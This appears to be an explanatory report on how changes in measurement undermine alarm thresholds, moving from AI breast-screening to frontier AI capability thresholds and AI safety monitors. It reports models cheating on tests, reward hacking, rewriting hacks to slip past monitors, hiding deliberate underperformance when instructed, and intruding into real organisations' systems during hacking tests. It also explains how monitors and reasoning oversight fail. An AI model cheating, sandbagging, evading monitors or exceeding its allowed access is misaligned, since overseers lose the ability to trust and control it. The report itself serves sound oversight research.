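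The program's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it stays the same if all the scores rise but keep their order. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed that the program was recalling two to three times as many women as the human reader. The recall rate showed the problem, and it can be measured without waiting for diagnoses. At the study's average cancer rate, the 3,678 women screened under the first thresholds would have included about 29 with cancer, too few to measure sensitivity well.

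Kelly and colleagues attribute the high rates to differences between the 2016 and 2023 data, but do not separate the effects of changes in the women from those of changes in the equipment. Equipment may have contributed. In their older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, although the two groups of women may also have differed.

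One response is to set a separate threshold for each device. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single general threshold, using 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The data included 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. With 43 cancers, missing one more lowers measured sensitivity by more than two percentage points, so chance could considerably affect the threshold set for each device.

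### Who has to notice the change?

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer can then retrain its model within the plan's limits without applying again. The agency's December 2024 final guidance on such plans for AI asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes and how they will test them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that European Union device law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a product after its release.

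Both arrangements rely mainly on the manufacturer, which knows when it has changed the model but may not know when a hospital upgrades a scanner or buys an analyser. In Scotland, a rule triggered by changes to the AI program would have had no effect, because the program had not changed.

Manufacturers can look for such changes in the incoming data. *Distribution shift detection* tested ways of doing this in simulations, using the photographs of adequate quality from a collection of 186,266 retinal images. It found the methods effective, but it recommends trying them next on real shifts that a deployed product has encountered. An outside auditor might struggle to apply them because they require technical knowledge of the product. An alert also doesn't show whether the patients or the cameras have changed, so somebody still has to check when the equipment was upgraded. The hospital is more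 likely than the manufacturer to have those dates.

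## AI capability thresholds when the tests change, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the largest AI models run many of the tests on those models themselves, so they usually know when a measurement has changed, unlike the maker of a breast-screening program. But a new model may pass nearly every test that used to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The company then has to judge the model another way, against a threshold it wrote with the old tests in mind.

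Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the companies have said they will apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on dangerous requests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of those companies compare test results with their thresholds.

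The measurement chain here starts with the version of the model that the company tests. It also includes the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness (the software, tools, prompts and limits the model runs with). It usually ends with someone deciding whether the results amount to the ability that the framework describes.

### Thresholds in words, ratios and alert scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. It describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise a High model's risks before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

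Most of these thresholds describe an ability in words. In biology, for example, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. One threshold, Critical in self-improvement, includes a number. A model can meet it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't say which test would establish either of these. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, refers readers to the system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with its models. In May 2026, OpenAI added a document on its legal duties but kept the framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

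Google DeepMind has the closest thing to an engineer's alarm threshold. Its Critical Capability Levels are also descriptions, but a 2025 version of its framework paired them with "early warning evaluations", each with a specific alert threshold. A score above that threshold means a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so staff look more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google concluded after further testing that the model had not reached the critical level.

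That September, Google DeepMind (2025) described building on the early-warning tests with a broader assessment of each model's capabilities and risks. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, adds a new kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

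The third framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the two ways the company can meet its threshold for automated research: a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The second contains a number, but it is a ratio of two rates of progress, and its value depends on how Anthropic measures them.

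Anthropic defines its biological thresholds without numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the first is the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second is the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. It had revised the threshold for new weapons in May and published a marked-up copy of the changes, but its only explanation was that the new wording better tracked the threat of concern.

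An alert score can go out of date when somebody changes the test harness, as the Scottish recall threshold did when the scanners' software changed. A threshold described in words does not have this problem, but somebody has to decide again after every change of test what the new results imply, and outsiders may find that decision hard to check.

### The same model at 11 hours or 270

METR's time horizon is a good illustration of how much a result can depend on method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

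$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If few of the tasks are very long, a handful of results can determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR revised its task set two months later, and its figure for the same model rose to just under four hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

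In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how one treats these attempts, and that question mattered more than either revision.

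| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 corresponds to a year and a half of progress, and the March correction to less than six weeks.

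None of these treatments gives the model's true ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

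No safety threshold at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind depends on the time horizon, so the choice of method did not affect whether any of them was crossed. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below it under the standard method and above it under the other two.

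The harness can greatly affect a model's score even when nobody disputes the scoring method. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Suppose a model scores 60% on it with a standard harness and 95% with one that better manages what the model keeps in context during a long task.

The lower figure is fairer for comparing the model with its rivals, if they all ran in the standard harness. For a safety decision, the higher figure would often be more relevant, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the harness in which it performs best. No safety threshold depends on this benchmark either, but a developer that set an alert score using the standard harness and then switched to the other would see the model's score rise 35 points even though the model had not changed.

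### When Anthropic's tests ran out

Anthropic has replaced the tests behind a capability threshold several times and has documented the changes in more detail than most developers. Its first policy, from September 2023, specified placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own. In 2024 the company used different tasks without amending the policy. That October, it explained that it considered the new tasks a stronger test of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours, but conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first (policy update log, Anthropic, 2026).

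The measurement changed while the threshold stayed the same, and the public learned of the change afterwards. The new tasks may well have been better, but the log doesn't include results for both sets on the same model, so a reader can't tell whether the new set was easier or harder to pass.

A more serious replacement followed in 2025. That March, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model scored near the top of all the automated tests the company used to rule out that capability.

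A test loses its value for ruling out an ability when models without that ability can also pass it. Suppose a fifth of new models have a dangerous ability, and 95% of those pass a test, compared with 10% of the others. A model that fails then has only about a 1% chance of having the ability, which is a good reason to rule it out. If later models are so practised at this kind of task that 90% of those without the ability also pass, a pass raises the chance from 20% to just 21%. Few models fail, so the test rarely rules the ability out.

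Anthropic turned to its staff for estimates, asking heavy users of Opus 4.5 how much it multiplied their productivity. The median answer was two times, and the mean was above three. In the February 2026 system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, the company based its decision on the capability threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

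Even if the sixteen people had been a random sample of all the staff, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with 17% of staff taking the opposite view. They were also judging a model that had been available for only a short time, and giving their opinion to an employer with an interest in the answer. But they used the model every day for the work in question, which no benchmark task fully reproduces.

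In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also cited a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests.

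Anthropic explained this replacement in a notice on 10 February, admitting that ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also took what a plant engineer would call a compensatory measure by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and show how it had reduced them. The report gave outsiders part of the protection that the threshold was meant to trigger, without depending on the survey.

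Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy, and this time it changed the threshold. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning and said the substance had not significantly changed.

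The two readings are far apart in practice. On the first, one could have argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold in November 2025, going by its own staff's median estimate. The second is harder to meet because AI does not speed up everything. If half the time needed to develop a model goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the other half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast:

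$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

By October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

Anthropic also began using its own models as judges. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that grades the company's research work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, fully autonomous. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's models rated the work, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate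 AI's work. Switching to a newer model for the ratings could change the share even if the work stayed the same. The index has no safety threshold attached.

### Has progress doubled?

After April 2026 the wording of the twofold threshold was reasonably clear, but Anthropic still had to measure the acceleration. It combines many benchmark results into one index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast the index rises in two periods. If $s_1$ is the recent slope and $s_0$ the slope in the baseline period, the acceleration is

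$$A = \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

An error in the baseline shifts the result as much as an error in the recent data. METR thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20% steeper, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 1.58. Under the policy, Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

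In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

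The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

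The estimates then rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in Claude Opus 5.5's system card to about 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data, estimated 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the last increase to including models that Anthropic had not yet released.

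When a developer keeps its best models to itself, an index of released models understates the developer's capabilities, even if its rate of progress hasn't changed. If the developer paused all releases but kept training, the index would stop rising while the internal models improved, and an alarm based on the index would never sound.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2. METR judged the plausible range to be wider, from 1.3 to 3, after allowing for more than the statistical error. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

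On 10 November, Anthropic reported in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the card assessed one model, while the filing assessed where the company's research was heading.

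The evidence changed this time, from benchmark results to forecasts. The threshold stayed the same, since the policy already allowed Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. The change makes sense because benchmarks measure research that has already taken place, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will act late. Engineers place a setpoint short of the safety limit for the same reason.

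But according to Zinner, the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR had seen some of the forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

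On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was voluntary and not a response to any incident.

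### Numbers, judgement or precaution

Some critics want thresholds that a company cannot reinterpret once it has seen the results. Mowshowitz, who also wrote *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's rewritten policy relies on flexible argument and that the company can change the text at any time, which makes trust its central principle. A fixed number would leave less room for reinterpretation. xAI adopted one in 2025, aiming to release a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test. Anyone with access to the model can check the result, and the company would find it awkward to change the number after a failure.

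A numerical threshold commits a developer only if the rest of the measurement is fixed too. A 40-hour threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have constrained its developer unless the developer had said in advance how it would count cheating. The developer would also have had to fix the tasks, the harness and the model version, and a test specified that closely will eventually be too easy. A fixed score is more useful as a trigger for closer examination, which is how Google DeepMind uses it. If the score triggers an examination too early, the result is some extra testing. It can still do so too late, so the company has to recheck the score whenever the test changes.

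The case for overall judgement is that people can weigh evidence that no single score captures. METR did this when it found no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol but still reached a view of the risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, adds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

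Anthropic's record in 2026 is evidence for both sides. Anthropic judged that it had met the twofold threshold before any benchmark had clearly shown a doubling, whereas a fixed numerical rule would have had to wait for one. But METR had found the reasoning in the February report inadequate, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its view that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public knows this because Anthropic gave an outside evaluator access. Without that access, a reader of the August report could not have told 1.97 from 1.3. Judgement is therefore much more credible when someone independent can see the evidence, though redactions limit how much this helps.

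OpenAI has used a third approach, treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic had taken a similar approach under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed the lower safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month it applied the higher safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

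The argument for this rule is about costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, $H$ the harm that safeguards would then prevent and $S$ the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying when

$$p > \frac{S}{H}$$

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify them. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm. The rule also deals sensibly with a test that has stopped working by raising the alarm, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger could no longer raise one.

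Astra is the most consequential example so far. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September. The precaution gained the company more than three weeks, during which it was strengthening its monitoring and containment of models in training.

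One objection is that safeguards burden people who have done nothing wrong, as over-classification does around a nuclear plant. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Fable 5.1, the general release of the same model as Mythos 5.1, will block some harmless requests. Another objection is that once no test can rule out an ability, every new model counts as having crossed the threshold, so the label no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. This loses information, but the safeguards still work, and a developer can try to recover the distinction with a harder test.

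A third objection is that companies are more tempted to rule out a threshold when crossing it would burden them more. OpenAI could add filters to ChatGPT agent fairly easily, but treating a model as Critical affects the company's own research. In February 2026, Anthropic said that AI R&D-4 was increasingly difficult to rule out, then ruled it out based on 16 opinions. Under OpenAI's rule, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

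On the evidence so far, the precautionary rule works best when a measurement is lost or doubtful, at least where the safeguards already exist. It still depends on good tests, because a poor one can lead a developer to rule out a dangerous ability that the model has. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of having badly underestimated its models low. If a developer ruled out an ability based on such a test, customers could still obtain it by asking the model to reason step by step.

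## AI monitors and test environments after a configuration change, 2025 and 2026

Some safeguards that follow from a capability threshold have their own alarm thresholds. An AI monitor is a model or program that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm when the score is too high. A company may apply a capability threshold only a few times a year, when it has a new model to judge, but a monitor's threshold applies to every session, and somebody has to deal with the alarms.

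### How many alarms can people review?

Suppose a monitor scores a million sessions a day and staff can review 200 alarms. Almost all sessions are harmless, so the highest tolerable false-positive rate is about 200 in a million, or 0.02%. Engineers run the monitor on a sample of past traffic and choose the score that only 0.02% of the sessions exceed. In a sample of 50,000, that is only ten sessions, so chance alone could put the actual number of alarms anywhere from about 100 to 350 a day.

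The sample contains too few cases of misconduct to show much about how much of it the monitor catches. Developers measure that separately, using examples they collected or staged. In April 2026 Anthropic reported the results of a test like this for the monitor it used while training Claude Mythos Preview. The examples were reward hacks, in which a model earns a high grade without properly doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue.

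Anthropic then had the model rewrite detected examples to make them less noticeable. After one rewrite, detection rates were 1 to 60% lower, but every hack was still above the threshold for a severe issue. After repeated rewriting, about 40% of the hacks had fallen below that threshold. Anthropic considers the test with repeated rewriting unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

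Reviewers also need time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In the invented example, if each of the 200 daily alarms takes 20 minutes to check, almost three reviewers have to be on duty at all times. Twice as many alarms would require more reviewers or halt a lot of harmless work. The easiest remedy would be to raise the threshold, as people at Taum Sauk raised the probes that kept tripping the pumps.

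Many systems save effort by working in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes classifiers that pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can page staff. Each stage has its own threshold. If the classifiers catch 90% of harmful cases and the investigator confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. If a change to the model lowers the classifiers' catch rate to 50%, the system catches 45%, even though the investigator still confirms 90% of the harmful cases it receives.

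### What changes a monitor's scores

A new model is the most obvious change. Some of OpenAI's monitors are activation classifiers, which score patterns in a model's internal state instead of its text. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. Reusing an old classifier would be like leaving the old detector's conversion factor in the database at Waterford. The need to recalibrate a monitor that reads text is easier to overlook, because its scores will still look plausible with a new model.

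Longer sessions raise the number of false alarms if the monitor scores each action separately. If a harmless action sets off the alarm with probability $f$, and the actions are independent, a session of $n$ actions sets it off with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.01%, a session of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and one of 2,000 actions has an 18% chance. Longer sessions can also contain misconduct that no single action reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model exposed failures the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more. It judged everything they missed to be of low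 severity. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

New tools and interfaces can split a session into pieces. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's customers normally reads the reasoning, actions and conversation together. Some programming requests have no lasting identifier, so the monitor scores them but can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation. If OpenAI chose the threshold using whole sequences, harm spread over several of these requests would probably score too low. The card doesn't report how the threshold performs on them.

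Outside testers often get a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when Astra worked on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI planned to use summaries for monitoring during its own cyber tests. If 80% of summaries were missing at random and the evidence of misconduct were in only one, a monitor that relied on the summaries could catch at most 20% of cases, whatever its alarm threshold.

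Changing the monitor's instructions has a similar effect to changing its input. OpenAI expanded the categories of misconduct it tracks from 6 to 11. A monitor that looks for more kinds of misconduct will tend to flag more sessions even if the model behaves as before, so alarm counts from the two versions aren't comparable. OpenAI avoided this problem in its Astra tests by running the new monitor on both the new model and the old one.

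### GPT-6 Astra under the same monitor

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare the two, OpenAI gave them the same sets of tasks, mostly from a suite that its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models, answering questions about each transcript, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. A grader supplied the correct answers.

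The score combines the share of true cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it correctly clears.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence that the monitor needs. Astra sometimes wrote almost no reasoning. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. The monitor may also work better on its own model's phrasing than on Astra's, which would exaggerate the difference, but that is a guess.

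The "medium" reasoning effort setting made the drop larger because it kept its name even though Astra writes substantially less at that setting than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored lower at that setting on almost every test. A customer who switches to Astra and leaves the effort at medium changes the measurement without adjusting the monitor, as AmerenUE did when it replaced its gauges and kept 1,596 feet as the full level.

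One test used coding tasks with no honest solution. When both models' reasoning was short and of similar length, the monitor still did worse with Astra. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the monitor's threshold for treating reasoning as suspicious, and partly to Astra's milder descriptions of its actions. When both models' reasoning was longer, the monitor did slightly worse with GPT-5.6 Sol because it flagged suspicious-looking reasoning that had not led to cheating. The same monitor therefore had different detection and false-positive rates for each model.

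The largest difference appeared when OpenAI instructed the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sabotaged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none from either model. The change of model therefore sharply reduced the reasoning monitor's detection rate, while the production monitor's first stage was already ineffective against this kind of misconduct.

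A monitor that reads both a model's reasoning and its actions protects against some of this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, such a monitor caught every successful attack, and OpenAI's production monitor also reads both. OpenAI points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

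#### Fewer alarms from a better model?

In a simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but the monitor would also raise fewer flags if it caught less of Astra's misconduct. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have produced these counts by detecting Astra's misconduct 47% as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

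That seems unlikely for serious misconduct such as deleting data without permission, which is visible in the actions. OpenAI is probably right about the direction of the change, but its estimate of the size of the improvement is accurate only if detection rates were equal, and its other tests give reason to doubt that they were.

AISI's tests suggest why Astra writes less. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

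OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the difference. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which data passes repeatedly through the same layers of the network. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

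OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that a model is aligned. If it expresses that limit as a score, it will also have to keep the calculation the same. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new way to filter noisy cases out of the score, which OpenAI used for Astra. The same model may get different scores under the old and new methods.

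### When a grader reads the reasoning

OpenAI also considered whether training had taught Astra to reveal less. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader rewards some of a model's attempts. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models often state in their reasoning that they intend to cheat. Strong supervision of that reasoning can teach them to hide the intention and keep cheating.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 90 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches those 90. The developer then trains the model with a grader that penalises any admission. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Afterwards it cheats on 40 tasks and admits it on 20.

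| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model cheats | 100 | 40 |
| Alarms | 90 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |

Alarms have fallen by 78% and cheating by 60%. Retesting the monitor on the old transcripts would still give a detection rate of 90%, because they contain the old admissions. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much if the reasoning no longer contains anything to score.

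Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from graders. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind. Anthropic follows a similar practice, but it has disclosed a technical error that gave the grading code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In August, according to Webull, an investors' news feed, Anthropic estimated that such leaks had affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it planned to reduce the share to below 0.1%.

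The percentages don't show how much the detection rate fell, if it did, because some of those graders may have ignored the reasoning, and a habit that a model learns in 8% of episodes may spread to the rest. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in the original wording. But the test can't detect things that the model left out of its reasoning.

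Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these errors make later evidence harder to interpret, since an innocent explanation in a model's reasoning might result from that training. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, the problem may carry over. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report depends little on monitoring reasoning, which limits the damage to its conclusions. Avoiding the error may not be enough, because monitoring Astra became harder even though OpenAI found no sign of significant grading pressure.

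### Tests that could reach the real internet

The incidents of summer 2026 also involved changed conditions, but in most of them no monitor was scoring the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had left internet access on.

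Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs came from three incidents. In the incident Anthropic considers to have had the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

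Anthropic had run the models without its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring to measure what they could do unaided. It accepts that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, but nobody had checked every route to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months when Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The software registry's own security systems, which didn't depend on the assumption that the test was isolated, removed the malicious package after about an hour.

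Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but its report gives no scores for the six runs, so outsiders can't tell how far above the threshold they would have been. The public threshold also may not suit these tests. A classifier for customers presumably assumes that most sessions are not attacks, while every run of a hacking exercise is an attack that the tester requested, so the same threshold would also stop the legitimate runs. A simpler alarm would react to any connection from the test network to the outside. If the network is supposed to be isolated, one such connection is too many, so the alarm needs no sample of past traffic.

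In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic found that the models were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and considered these cases more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic can now say that there were no other incidents.

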